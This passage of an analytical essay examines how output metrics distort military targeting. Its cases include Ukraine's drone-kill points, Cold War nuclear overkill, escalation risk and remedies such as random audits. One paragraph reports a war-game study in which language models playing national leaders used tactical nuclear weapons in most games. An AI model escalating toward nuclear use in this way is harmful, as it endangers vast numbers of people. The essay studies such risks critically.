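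The sceptics mostly accept that Russian losses are enormous but doubt that they will decide the war. Franz-Stefan Gady, an analyst in Vienna, told the Post that Russia was probably losing more men than it recruited but was "not going to run out of manpower". Its forces in Ukraine were neither growing nor shrinking much. Emil Kastehelmi, of the Finnish analysis group Black Bird Group, pointed out that Ukraine's reports did not separate the dead from the wounded, and that some of the wounded might return to the front.

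This second point matters a great deal for a crossover strategy. By NATO's September figures, about 22,000 of the 50,000 survived. If half of those survivors eventually returned to the front, Russia's permanent loss would be 39,000, and recruiting 40,000 men that month would have been enough to replace it.

Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the losses hurt Russia by preventing it from building reserves. But he thinks "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war, and he attaches more importance to strikes further behind the front. *Ukraine has changed the math of the war*, a 2026 analysis from the Ukrainian outlet Texty, makes a broader criticism. It credits drones with saving Ukraine from the collapse that many Western analysts privately predicted in 2024, but argues that Ukraine's present strategy is enough to keep fighting without showing how to end the war on acceptable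 terms. Ukraine's own people, power stations and factories are also being worn down, which a monthly total of Russian losses does not measure.

#### The objection to prizes

The reward itself also raises objections. Levy argues of Gaza that a body count can come to encourage killing, and the argument is stronger where units are rewarded for the count and publicly ranked by it. Defenders can reply that these units would be attacking Russian soldiers anyway, since Russia invaded and is still advancing in places, and that the points mainly decide who gets the next batch of drones. That seems right for most strikes.

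The video check is less reassuring in marginal cases. The soldier in the April video threw his hands above his head and began to run. He may have been panicking, or he may have been trying to surrender, and the law of war forbids attacking someone who clearly intends to surrender. A checker who asks only whether the strike happened would approve the claim either way. If a death earned more points than a serious wound, a crew would also have a reason to attack a helpless, wounded man again. The point values are secret, so outsiders cannot rule this out. Video could make the scheme more lawful than an unrecorded war if checkers refused points for such strikes and passed the footage to investigators.

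### Where kill counts mislead less

Russian soldiers, unlike the Viet Cong, generally wear uniforms and approach from a known direction. Civilians are probably much scarcer where drones attack almost anything that moves than they were in the villages of the Mekong Delta. Some people do remain in front-line towns, however, and the ministry's totals have no category for strikes later found to have hit a civilian. The error rate is therefore unknown, though it would have to be extremely high to resemble that of Operation Speedy Express.

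Ukraine can also check the count against a map, which Westmoreland could not do. If reported Russian losses doubled while Russia advanced faster, something would be wrong with the reports or with the strategy. But the map is less clear than it used to be. According to the Texty analysis, isolated foxholes have replaced the continuous front line, and groups of one to four soldiers infiltrate through the enormous gaps between them. It can be hard to tell who holds a field there, and a lone figure on a screen is harder to identify than a column of tanks.

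The number of dead is also a better measure of progress toward the goal than it was in Vietnam. Russia takes ground by sending infantry forward, so stopping the infantry stops the advance. In a village where the Viet Cong taxed and recruited, killing a guerrilla squad might change very little.

As in Vietnam, counting has the weakness that the enemy can reduce its losses by fighting less. Russia's losses are high partly because it keeps attacking. Zelensky said that Russia could stop the losses by choosing a ceasefire, according to Zoria (2026), in *Russia set a record for losses in October*. If Russia called off its assaults, Ukraine would have achieved much of what it wants, and the monthly count would fall sharply. Units would earn fewer points, and officials would miss the 50,000 goal by a wide margin, which a government that took the goal literally would have to treat as a failure.

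### Footage as training data

The scheme's main link to AI is its archive. Avengers Labs, a platform built by the team behind DELTA, holds around five million annotated battlefield images, most of them from DELTA. Developers use the images to train software that recognises tanks, infantry, drones and other targets. An existing Avengers system analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month. Ukraine gave Britain access to the platform in August 2026 and Denmark in November.

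People still seem to decide which claims earn points. In April Fedorov promised better video verification and data analysis, but that doesn't necessarily mean software will approve claims. Software could usefully search for duplicate claims, because the search is tedious for a person and the results are easy to check. Letting the model that finds targets also confirm hits would be riskier, because it would probably repeat its own mistakes.

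The points may also affect the data used to train the next model. Units have most reason to upload clear footage of successful strikes on valuable targets, and when officials double the points for a drone operator, units should upload more footage of drone operators. A crew that looks closely at a figure, decides it is a civilian and flies on earns no points for its footage. DELTA also collects live video, so some of these cases may be in the archive, but someone would have to find and label them. Ukraine could avoid this gap, which Israel's training data had in 2021, by awarding a few points for well-documented decisions not to strike, though it would then have to check those claims as well.

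## Could pressure for output widen a war or affect nuclear planning?

Ukraine can check its count of Russian losses against video and a map, but American nuclear planners in the Cold War had no attacks to check, so they relied on predictions. They set a required probability of success for each target and assigned weapons until they reached it. This requirement created demand for bombs, though it was not a throughput metric, because nobody was judging the planners by targets per day. The historian David Alan Rosenberg described the result in "The Origins of Overkill" (1983), an article on American nuclear strategy from 1945 to 1960.

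### From a percentage to a number of weapons

If each weapon independently has a 70 percent chance of destroying a target, the chance that at least one of $n$ weapons destroys it is $1-0.3^n$.

| Weapons per target | Chance of destroying it | Weapons for 1,000 targets | Targets destroyed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1,000 | 700 |
| 2 | 91% | 2,000 | 910 |
| 3 | 97.3% | 3,000 | 973 |

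A 90 percent requirement therefore takes two weapons per target, and a 97 percent requirement takes three. The first thousand weapons destroy 700 targets, while the third thousand destroy only 63 more. Even 63 may be optimistic, because failures are not always independent. If a missile launcher has moved, for example, all three weapons miss it.

Planners reasoned this way for the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, SIOP-62, which combined the armed services' separate nuclear plans in 1961. Most of their percentages concerned delivery, the chance that at least one weapon would reach its release point. President Eisenhower had approved a minimum of 75 percent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing for President Kennedy, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), explains that planners scheduled weapons against each target "until the desired assurance was obtained".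 They wanted 95 percent for targets that directly threatened the United States, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). Rosenberg's evidence suggests that they sought as much as 97 percent for the 200 most important aiming points.

The average across the plan was 85 percent, ten points above the 75 percent minimum, according to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). Some of the excess may come from rounding up to whole weapons. If each weapon works 70 percent of the time, meeting a 75 percent requirement takes two, which gives a 91 percent chance that at least one works. At full strength, the plan assigned 3,267 weapons to 1,060 aiming points, about three for each.

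Planners had good reason to want a high probability of destroying each listed target, since one surviving Soviet bomber could destroy an American city. But even near-certainty of destroying each one would not have made it nearly certain that American cities would be safe. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that even a pre-emptive American attack would severely damage only 42 percent of Soviet strategic attack forces. Aiming more weapons at known bases could not destroy forces that had left them or that nobody had found.

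Planners also counted the extra weapons when they calculated the chance of success, but their fallout estimates assumed that only one weapon would explode at each aiming point. If three weapons each have a 70 percent chance of arriving, about two will explode on average. The Joint Chiefs changed this rule for the next plan, SIOP-63. Planners then found that they could not keep fallout within the limits everywhere, even after choosing smaller weapons and raising the height of the explosions.

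### More targets and more weapons

In 1948 American planners expected to use 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. Large cities don't move and their number hardly changes, so it is fairly easy to calculate how many weapons would destroy them (Leitenberg, 2026). The number of military targets has no such natural limit. In 1949 the Joint Chiefs added targets whose loss would slow a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and in 1950 they gave first priority to attacking the Soviet Union's ability to deliver atomic bombs.

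By 1955 this had led planners to identify some 960 airfields as potential targets, Rosenberg writes in a later paper in the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994). Assigning two weapons to each airfield would have used 1,920 of the 2,280 in that year's stockpile. By 1961 the stockpile had passed 23,000 weapons.

Some of this growth reflected a real change in the threat, because Soviet nuclear forces were expanding and better intelligence was revealing more of them. Planners were also selective, choosing the 3,729 installations in SIOP-62 from more than 80,000 candidates and grouping those that a single weapon could destroy.

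But the supply of weapons also influenced the plan. Pacific Command's representative complained in 1961 that if planners kept their existing approach, SIOP-63 would be a plan "which found use for all forces and weapons made available". The Joint Chiefs' guidance for SIOP-63 set no maximum level of damage, and let planners seek a higher probability of damage against certain targets if they had enough weapons. A planner with a spare weapon could raise the probability for a target from 91 to 97.3 percent. If that became the new standard, the next plan would need the extra weapon. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reported in 1991 that the Pentagon had for decades expanded its target list "to keep pace with nuclear warhead production".

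Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, benefited from large requirements. *First Substantive Release of Early SIOP Histories* (Burr, 2007) quotes Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the planning staff from 1961 to 1963, as saying that overkill built up SAC's prestige and "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget". Johnson came from the Navy, which was competing with SAC and had its own reason to favour a shorter target list. The Navy's Polaris submarines could destroy 232 targets, supposedly enough to destroy Russia. When Eisenhower's budget director, Maurice Stans, asked defence officials why the country also needed bombers and other missiles, he was told "that was someone else's problem", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

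### Counting blast and leaving out fire

In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden asks why planners left fire out of their damage predictions. By the early 1950s, Air Force analysts could predict blast damage quite accurately with a numerical system. They knew that nuclear explosions could start huge fires, but thought these depended on too many conditions to predict. Before one test in 1953, officials made a house highly fire-resistant so that they could measure blast better. In *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, Burr (2004) reports Eden's "very conservative estimate" that mass fires double the damage from modern nuclear weapons.

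Blast-only predictions understated the damage a nuclear bomb would do, which could lead planners to call for more weapons than they needed. Body counts in Vietnam erred in the other direction, overstating what soldiers had achieved, but they could also increase the demand for output. Suppose that counting fire damage raises one weapon's chance of destroying a target from 70 to 90 percent. A 90 percent requirement then takes one weapon instead of two, and a 97 percent requirement takes two instead of three. The reduction would be much smaller if most failures were bombers shot down on the way, because counting fire damage doesn't change the chance that a weapon reaches its target.

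Senior officials raised concerns about SIOP-62's damage criteria while the plan was still new. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, noted that the damage at Hiroshima would not have met them. For a city the size of Nagasaki, the criteria called for three 80-kiloton weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004). Their combined yield was about eleven times that of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In June 1961 the planning staff replied that firestorms "may or may not occur".

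In *Whole World on Fire* (2005), a review of Eden's book, the physicist Peter Zimmerman accuses her of alleging a conspiracy to hide the effects of fire and argues that nobody had reliable methods for calculating mass fires until the 1980s. Eden replies in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that she blamed entrenched ways of thinking and explicitly rejected organisational self-interest as the explanation. Zimmerman's point is a reasonable defence of the planners of 1960, but a weaker defence of what happened in the early 1990s. By then, government-funded researchers had developed a method for predicting fire damage. The planning staff's deputy director, Vice Admiral Michael Colley, who said that "fire is gravy", cancelled the research.

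### How the list shrank

Civilian leaders first limited the supply of weapons. In the 1960s Defense Secretary McNamara's office took over formally stating how many nuclear weapons the country needed. The Joint Chiefs' 1961 requirements would have doubled the stockpile of 23,000 by the end of the decade, but the stockpile levelled off at about 32,500.

The target list took much longer to shrink. Kristensen (2001) reports in *The Matrix of Deterrence* that it fell from some 16,000 targets in the mid-1980s to about 7,000 in 1991, and gives unofficial estimates of 2,500 to 3,000 by 2001. According to the Los Angeles Times, the 1991 review removed about 1,000 targets in Eastern Europe and doubtful ones in the Soviet Union, such as unmanned command posts and reserve airstrips. Reviewers also relaxed rules that had put four or more weapons on some targets. General Lee Butler, the new head of SAC,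 promised to examine every proposed target and every weapon assigned to it.

Each cut also reduced the apparent need for weapons. A 1991 SAC study used a rule of thumb of 20 warheads per eight aiming points, so removing 1,000 aiming points would lower the requirement by 2,500 warheads. Growth was therefore reversible, and military leaders themselves had asked for the review. But the review came as the Warsaw Pact was collapsing, budgets were falling and an arms treaty was about to reduce the arsenal, so the cuts do not show that a careful review would have achieved as much in 1975.

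### From fast conventional strikes to a wider war

There is no documented case of a throughput metric causing nuclear escalation. The concern about today's conventional targeting rests on reasoning, partial analogies and war games. It is mostly about what the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) calls inadvertent escalation. This happens when a state escalates a conflict without expecting to, probably because it has crossed a rival's threshold without realising it.

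Faster strikes could leave a defender less time to work out what an attacker intends. Suppose an attacker plans to strike 500 air-defence and supply sites and nothing else. At 50 a day, the campaign takes ten days, and the defender has time to see that its nuclear bases remain untouched. At 1,000 a day, it takes twelve hours, and the defender's leaders may have to choose a response before they know where the attacks will stop.

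Their existing fears would affect that choice. According to Burr, former Soviet officials told interviewers that they had consistently feared an American first strike during a crisis and had therefore wanted the option to strike first. The American plan contained a pre-emptive option too. AI might make misreading less likely, because it can improve warning as well as targeting. In its summary of *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), SIPRI lists both effects but still concludes that AI could raise the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation.

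An attacker could also hit something that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, a problem specialists call entanglement. A radar that guides air defences may also warn of a nuclear attack. Targeting software might rank a communications centre highly because many units depend on it, without having any information that those units include nuclear forces. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that attacks on a rival's battle networks could blind the rival and set off an escalation spiral. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) says entanglement is arguably more worrying than the use of AI in nuclear command systems.

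Striking more targets raises the risk of hitting a site with a nuclear role by mistake, even if staff check each target as carefully as before. If one target in a thousand has a nuclear role that the attacker has missed, a campaign of 100 strikes has about a 10 percent chance of hitting at least one such target, and a campaign of 1,000 strikes has about a 63 percent chance. A no-strike list can protect only sites whose nuclear role the attacker knows about, and states have good reason to keep those roles secret.

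Attacks on nuclear-related systems do not automatically lead to nuclear war, and two such attacks in 2025 did not lead to nuclear use. In June, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, though Russia had also used such aircraft for conventional strikes on Ukraine. SIPRI (2026) cites a Pravda.ru article warning that Russia might respond with a nuclear strike. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during its conflict with Pakistan that year. But two cases are weak evidence about a risk that might be small each time, and neither attack is known to have resulted from a quota.

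A depleted target list could make entanglement more likely. At the start of a war, a cautious staff might leave out national command centres, power supplies and bases near nuclear forces. If commanders still expect several hundred targets a day after the obvious ones run out, these are among the categories left to add. Staffs widened their lists in Kosovo, Lebanon and Gaza, but none of those enemies had nuclear weapons, so the cases don't show whether staffs would add targets linked to nuclear forces.

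### What recent war games tested

The most widely reported recent experiment is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had three language models play out nuclear crises against one another in 21 games. Before each decision, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 16. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception, as it tended to limit its strikes to military targets or avoid cities, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*.

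Panda and Reddie (2026) question the alarming headlines about such experiments in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. The experiments' main limitation for studying targeting speed is that the models stood in for national leaders, so the games did not test how a human staff behaves when software supplies more targets.

The Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) describes a war game held to study how the United States and its allies could discourage escalation and end a war. In the scenario, Russia enters a Baltic state, the war goes badly for Russia, and it makes limited use of nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. North Korea attacks with conventional weapons at the same time. The organisers wrote the Russian nuclear use into the scenario, so it is not evidence that players would have chosen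 it.

Researchers could test this directly by giving several groups of officers the same crisis and varying only the number of targets their software proposes, or whether superiors praise them for a high daily total. They could then compare how often each group struck a site with a nuclear role, and how a separate group playing the enemy interpreted the attacks.

### Could speed make escalation less likely?

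Quick, accurate strikes might end a war before it spreads. Suppose each day of a slow war carries a 0.5 percent chance of a dangerous escalation, and the war lasts 100 days. The total risk is 39 percent. If a faster campaign doubles the daily risk but ends the war in 20 days, the total falls to 18 percent. If the war still lasts 100 days, the total rises to 63 percent. A campaign that doubles the daily risk therefore has to cut the length of the war by more than half to lower the total risk.

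Evidence that faster targeting shortens wars is hard to find. JAPCC, the NATO-accredited centre, argues from Ukraine's experience that success in targeting depends more on how fast forces adapt their tactics than on superior weapons. That is a good reason to want a quick staff, but the war in Ukraine has lasted for years. The 2026 campaign against Iran also did not end quickly, although it began very fast.

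Military success against a nuclear power could also be dangerous. In the simulations described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, leaders tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a regional conventional war, not when their state was about to collapse. Tabletop exercises had similar results. A fast campaign could bring an enemy to that point sooner and leave less time to offer its leaders an acceptable way out. Somewhat reassuringly, nuclear use in the simulations usually remained limited and did not lead straight to an all-out exchange.

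## What keeps a count from replacing the goal?

No single rule would prevent all the failures in the earlier cases. A longer review cannot help a commander who has chosen the wrong objective, and an honest damage assessment comes too late for a family whose house the staff misidentified. So it makes sense to judge each remedy by the failure it addresses, the evidence for it, and the extra time, extra staff or missed targets it would involve.

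### Measuring effect and harm

Reporting the effects of strikes and the harm to civilians alongside the number of strikes would help headquarters notice when strikes are achieving little. For the invented fuel depot, the weekly report would give the number of strikes, the distance the armoured brigade still covered each day, and the number of civilians killed. If strikes doubled and the brigade kept moving, somebody would have to explain why. In Laos, a similar comparison showed more supplies getting through in a season when the number of trucks claimed as hit rose. But data on effects would still arrive late, so a commander in a hurry would probably look at the daily strike total first.

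A command can keep its count of civilian harm low by not investigating. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper said he knew of "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used in Iran, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. Some of those allegations may be wrong, but a command with one open investigation can hardly know which. Official counts can also leave out whole campaigns. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's total for 2025 excluded deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. A better report would also give the number of allegations received, investigated and still unresolved, so that a command that stopped investigating would show a growing backlog.

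Someone outside the striking command should assess the results of its strikes, because the command has an interest in favorable results. Ukraine does this to some extent by having Brave1 check units' videos. But outside assessors need access to the records. Airwars cannot see classified ones, and the Pentagon's own specialists can see them only if their superiors allow it. A command could also hand over only the files that make it look good, which is a reason to let the assessors choose which files they review.

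### Random audits

Suppose a headquarters approves 3,000 targets in a month. An auditor picks 100 of them at random, investigates each one and finds that 5 approvals were wrong. The estimated error rate is 5 percent. One standard way to calculate the uncertainty, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=0.05$, $n=100$ and $z=1.96$, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 2 to 11 percent. The best estimate is therefore 150 wrong approvals that month, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere between 60 and 330. If the auditor checked 400 files and found 20 errors, the interval would narrow to about 3 to 8 percent. At four hours a file, checking 100 files takes 33 twelve-hour shifts and checking 400 takes 133.

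An audit of 100 targets can reveal a serious problem but not a gradual decline. If the auditor found 5 errors one month and 9 the next, chance could easily explain the difference. The overall error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one category. If a tenth of the targets are homes, the sample will include about ten of them, and all 5 errors could be among those ten. The auditor should therefore take a larger sample from the categories where a mistake would kill the most people.

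An audit also needs evidence independent of the original file, such as a recent image, a different kind of intelligence or a witness. An auditor who checked the Minab compound against the database that listed it as military would have repeated the mistake. Suppose 12 of the 100 approvals are wrong, but 7 of those errors come from an old building register that the auditor also uses. The audit finds only the other 5, and its interval of 2 to 11 percent does not account for the 7 it missed, because the interval allows only for chance in which files were picked.

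Sometimes no evidence exists that would settle a case. If the auditor samples 100 cases, finds 5 errors and cannot settle another 20, the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 5 to 25 percent. A command could make itself look better by leaving out the unsettled cases or counting them as correct. It could also prepare files specially if it knew which ones the auditor would choose, so the auditor should choose them after approval. An audit before the strike can still save lives, while one afterwards may provide better evidence about who was there.

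### Rules for approving targets

An audit measures how often a staff makes mistakes, and approval rules are meant to prevent them. There is little public evidence on how the following rules would work in a targeting staff, and the case for them rests mainly on known failures they might have prevented.

An expiry date on target data would address outdated files, because the software would block approval if nobody had checked the evidence within a set period. In Minab, by contrast, commanders could reportedly bypass a warning. The period should depend on the target, since a mobile launcher's position may be useless after an hour, while a bunker may stay in place for decades. But a school can open beside the bunker, so the file needs separate expiry dates for the target and its surroundings. Rechecking 10,000 entries once a year, at half an hour each, would take slightly more than one reviewer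 working a 12-hour shift every day. Rechecking them every 90 days would take between four and five reviewers.

Staff could game this rule by entering a new date without examining any evidence. The system could require new evidence and the name of the person who examined it, although a tired analyst might still attach an image without studying it.

A minimum review time would address rubber-stamping, such as the 20-second approvals that one officer described in Gaza. With a minimum of ten minutes, a reviewer could approve at most 72 targets in a 12-hour shift. But a reviewer could open the file, do something else, and approve the target when the timer ran out. The rule would also waste time on easy cases, so it makes more sense for strikes on homes and other places where civilians are likely to be.

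A daily limit on approvals per reviewer would stop headquarters from raising output by asking the same people to work faster. With a limit of forty targets each, twenty reviewers could approve at most 800 a day, so some real targets would have to wait on busy days. Staff could evade the limit by sharing logins, adding untrained reviewers or entering twelve fuel tanks as one target. The limit could also turn into a quota, and a reviewer who had approved only twenty targets might feel pressure to find twenty more. Schmitt feared that Israel's daily limit on endangered civilians might become a quota in the same way.

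Recording rejections takes a few minutes per file and makes it easier to tell whether reviewers are exercising judgement. If they approve 95 percent of proposals, an auditor can examine the other 5 percent to see what reviewers catch. But if superiors treat a high rejection rate as proof of care, analysts can submit hopeless candidates for reviewers to reject. Reviewers in a hurry may also choose the first reason on the menu for every rejection, which would make the records less useful.

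Protected dissent helps when someone has noticed a mistake but cannot get others to take it seriously, as happened to the Israeli analyst who found Hamas's plans. One formal version is the red team, a group that looks for weaknesses in a plan independently of the people who wrote it. A commander could defeat the purpose by choosing agreeable members or by consulting them after deciding. Dissenters therefore need career protection and the power to hold a strike until someone outside the chain of command has answered them. Some of their objections will be wrong, and each will cause delay.

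### Changing the software

Software can make a reviewer's job easier by showing how it arrived at a recommendation. A useful display would list each piece of evidence with its date and origin, so a reviewer could see, for example, that three reports depended on one phone number. This should reduce automation bias, but only if people read it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) warns that staff may stop checking information because they assume the system has already done so. It also points out that image classifiers can be wrong while reporting high confidence. A written explanation could make over-trust worse, since a language model can produce a persuasive reason that has little to do with how the system calculated the score. Analysts might also pad the list with weak sources to make a file look stronger.

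Developers should also keep examples of non-targets, which the Israeli military's training data lacked in 2021. Recorded rejections can supply these examples, as long as someone checks that the reviewers were right. Even a large collection would add very little to training if most of its cases were easy, such as empty fields.

Fixing the threshold before anyone knows the quota would keep the quota from influencing it. Developers would test the model on people whose status had been independently established, decide what error rate was acceptable and record the threshold. In the invented population described earlier, they might choose 3.0 for a list of leads, which gives 449 names at 71 percent precision. If a commander then asked for 3,000 names, the list would still have 449, and anyone who wanted to lower the threshold would have to do so openly.

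A staff could raise the count without changing the cut-off by screening a second region or adjusting the model so that everyone's score rises. The record should therefore specify the model, the population and the expected precision as well as the cut-off. Developers would also have to repeat the test when conditions changed.

### The American civilian-harm programme

The United States had begun to build several of these remedies into its armed forces. In August 2022, after press reports on botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. According to Just Security, the plan put specialists in the regional commands to study civilian surroundings and assess harm. It also provided for a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and research, a common database, and red teams to help prevent mistaken identification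 of targets. ProPublica traces the strategy to work that began under the first Trump presidency.

The Pentagon was supposed to complete the plan's 11 objectives and 133 actions by the end of September 2025. Its inspector general (Department of Defense OIG, 2026) found that by February 2025 seven objectives were mostly complete and four were partly complete. None was fully complete by the deadline.

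Some of the problems came before the cuts. Many parts of the Pentagon struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not assign each action to an office until December 2024. Offices reported their own progress through an online tool, and a Pentagon policy official said its data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had checked the regional commands' reports. Even accurate data would not have shown whether fewer civilians were dying, because they covered only how many actions were complete.

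In early 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to cut the civilian-protection programme's staff by 65 percent, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish it. Nine commanders chose the 65 percent cut, and two asked to keep the whole programme, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command warned of an "increased risk of target misidentification", but the Army's civilian leadership called the programme redundant.

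By April 2026 the programme had largely stopped operating, although the Pentagon had not announced a formal decision. The steering committee no longer met, and the Army had stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors. *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) reports that the Army merged the center into its other policy offices, a move one official called "strategic sidelining".

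| Staff | Before the cuts | After | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | just under 200 | about two dozen | Defense One |
| Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 | The Intercept |
| Central Command's team | 16 | 1 | Defense One |
| The same | 10 | 1 | The Intercept |

The commanders' support is fairly good evidence that the programme was useful, because they would have had to deal with any delays it caused. It does not show how many lives the programme saved, and the center had been fully operating for only a short time, if at all. No one can say whether a full team at Central Command would have noticed the school in Minab. Before the cuts, the work cost about $80 million a year across all commands, less than 6 percent of what the Pentagon requested for its command-and-control work in 2025.

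As the staff shrank, the center developed an AI assistant to analyze information about civilians. In an Army exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time needed to produce an assessment by 97 percent. This could greatly help a team of one, but it is another measure of speed and does not show whether the assistant would notice a school next to a naval compound.

The programme may partly recover. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed that the center have a full-time staff of 70 and move from the Army to the Joint Staff, which would give it more influence. The commanders also supported this, and in August Defense One reported that a partial revival could come soon. Federal law still requires the Pentagon to have a civilian-casualty policy and run the center, but Colby rejected the inspector general's recommendation to write a plan for complying with the law.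 In September the United States sent no delegation when a civilian-protection group it had co-founded met at NATO headquarters (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

### A rule that a person must decide

Governments have found it easier to agree that people should stay involved in military decisions than to say how. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as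 saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Such a rule could matter a great deal for autonomous weapons, but it would add almost no new requirement for a decision-support system, in which a person already formally decides. An officer is involved whether approving a target takes one second or an hour. Bessent's wording also refers to "major" operations, not individual targets. A general could approve an operation with 1,000 targets by signing once, and even 12 hours spent on the list would allow an average of only about 43 seconds per target.

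A more useful rule would specify what the person must check and give them enough time to do it and the power to refuse. Countries would find it hard to verify one another's compliance, since a government could alter the logs, but they could still adopt such rules for their own forces without waiting for a treaty.

### Using AI for other staff work

Speeding up other work can also reduce the pressure on reviewers. In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed two uses of AI beyond finding targets.

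One example is supplying artillery units with ammunition. Units now send in stock reports that are often incomplete or inaccurate. Staff then combine these reports with information on trucks, routes and planned attacks, much of it in spreadsheets. The proposed system would keep a draft order and a delivery plan up to date for an officer to check. This is a good job for software because the output is close to the goal, and a battery can easily tell whether the right shells have arrived. A lorry sent to the wrong depot will also usually do less damage than a missile sent to the wrong building.

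The other is the joint air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process US staffs use to plan a day's air missions. Planners match each target with a weapon, an aircraft, a crew and often a refuelling tanker, so one late change can force them to alter many other missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software could cut the time needed to assign and schedule aircraft from 12–18 hours to a few hours, including review. A shared system could also prevent a dangerous clerical error, in which one headquarters moves a target to the no-strike list while another works from an old copy.

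The air tasking cycle overlaps with targeting, because one of its stages is developing and nominating targets. Faster scheduling or a steadier supply of shells could also increase the demand for targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that planners could use the time saved on ammunition to review their plans for longer, but warn that leaders may respond to capable software by further cutting the time and people for decisions. The systems they propose do not yet exist. They think the hardest part will be getting access to data that individual units keep in their own formats, not writing the software.

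### When delay costs lives

The main objection to slower approvals is that people die while staff wait, especially if the opponent moves faster. Suppose an enemy gun kills one person every ten minutes. A ten-minute review would lower the chance of striking the wrong place from 5 to 2 percent, and a mistaken strike would kill ten people. The review would prevent 0.3 deaths on average, but the gun would kill one person in the meantime, so in this example the review would do more harm than good. The objection is also strong in a large war, where a limit of 800 approvals a day might let much of an advancing army through.

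It is much weaker for planned strikes. If the target is a command bunker that will still be there next week, the same review saves the same 0.3 lives and the delay does almost no harm. Ten minutes is about 0.2 percent of the 72-hour air tasking cycle. Checking 300 planned targets for half an hour each would take 150 hours of work. Thirteen reviewers could do that in one shift while other planners assigned aircraft, so the checks would mainly require staff and add little delay.

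Commanders sometimes need to strike planned targets sooner. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two CSET researchers saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days for strikes on a couple of dozen known targets that had become priorities. Most of that wait came from coordinating aircraft, crews and tankers. Faster scheduling would have helped him without shortening the target checks. But if the whole cycle eventually took only a few hours, a half-hour check would become harder to fit in.

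Armed forces could exempt urgent targets from some of the rules, but staff would then have a reason to call more targets urgent. Headquarters could require a written reason for each exemption and audit a sample. Staff could easily justify an exemption for a launcher preparing to fire, but would struggle to justify one for a building that had been on the list for ten years.
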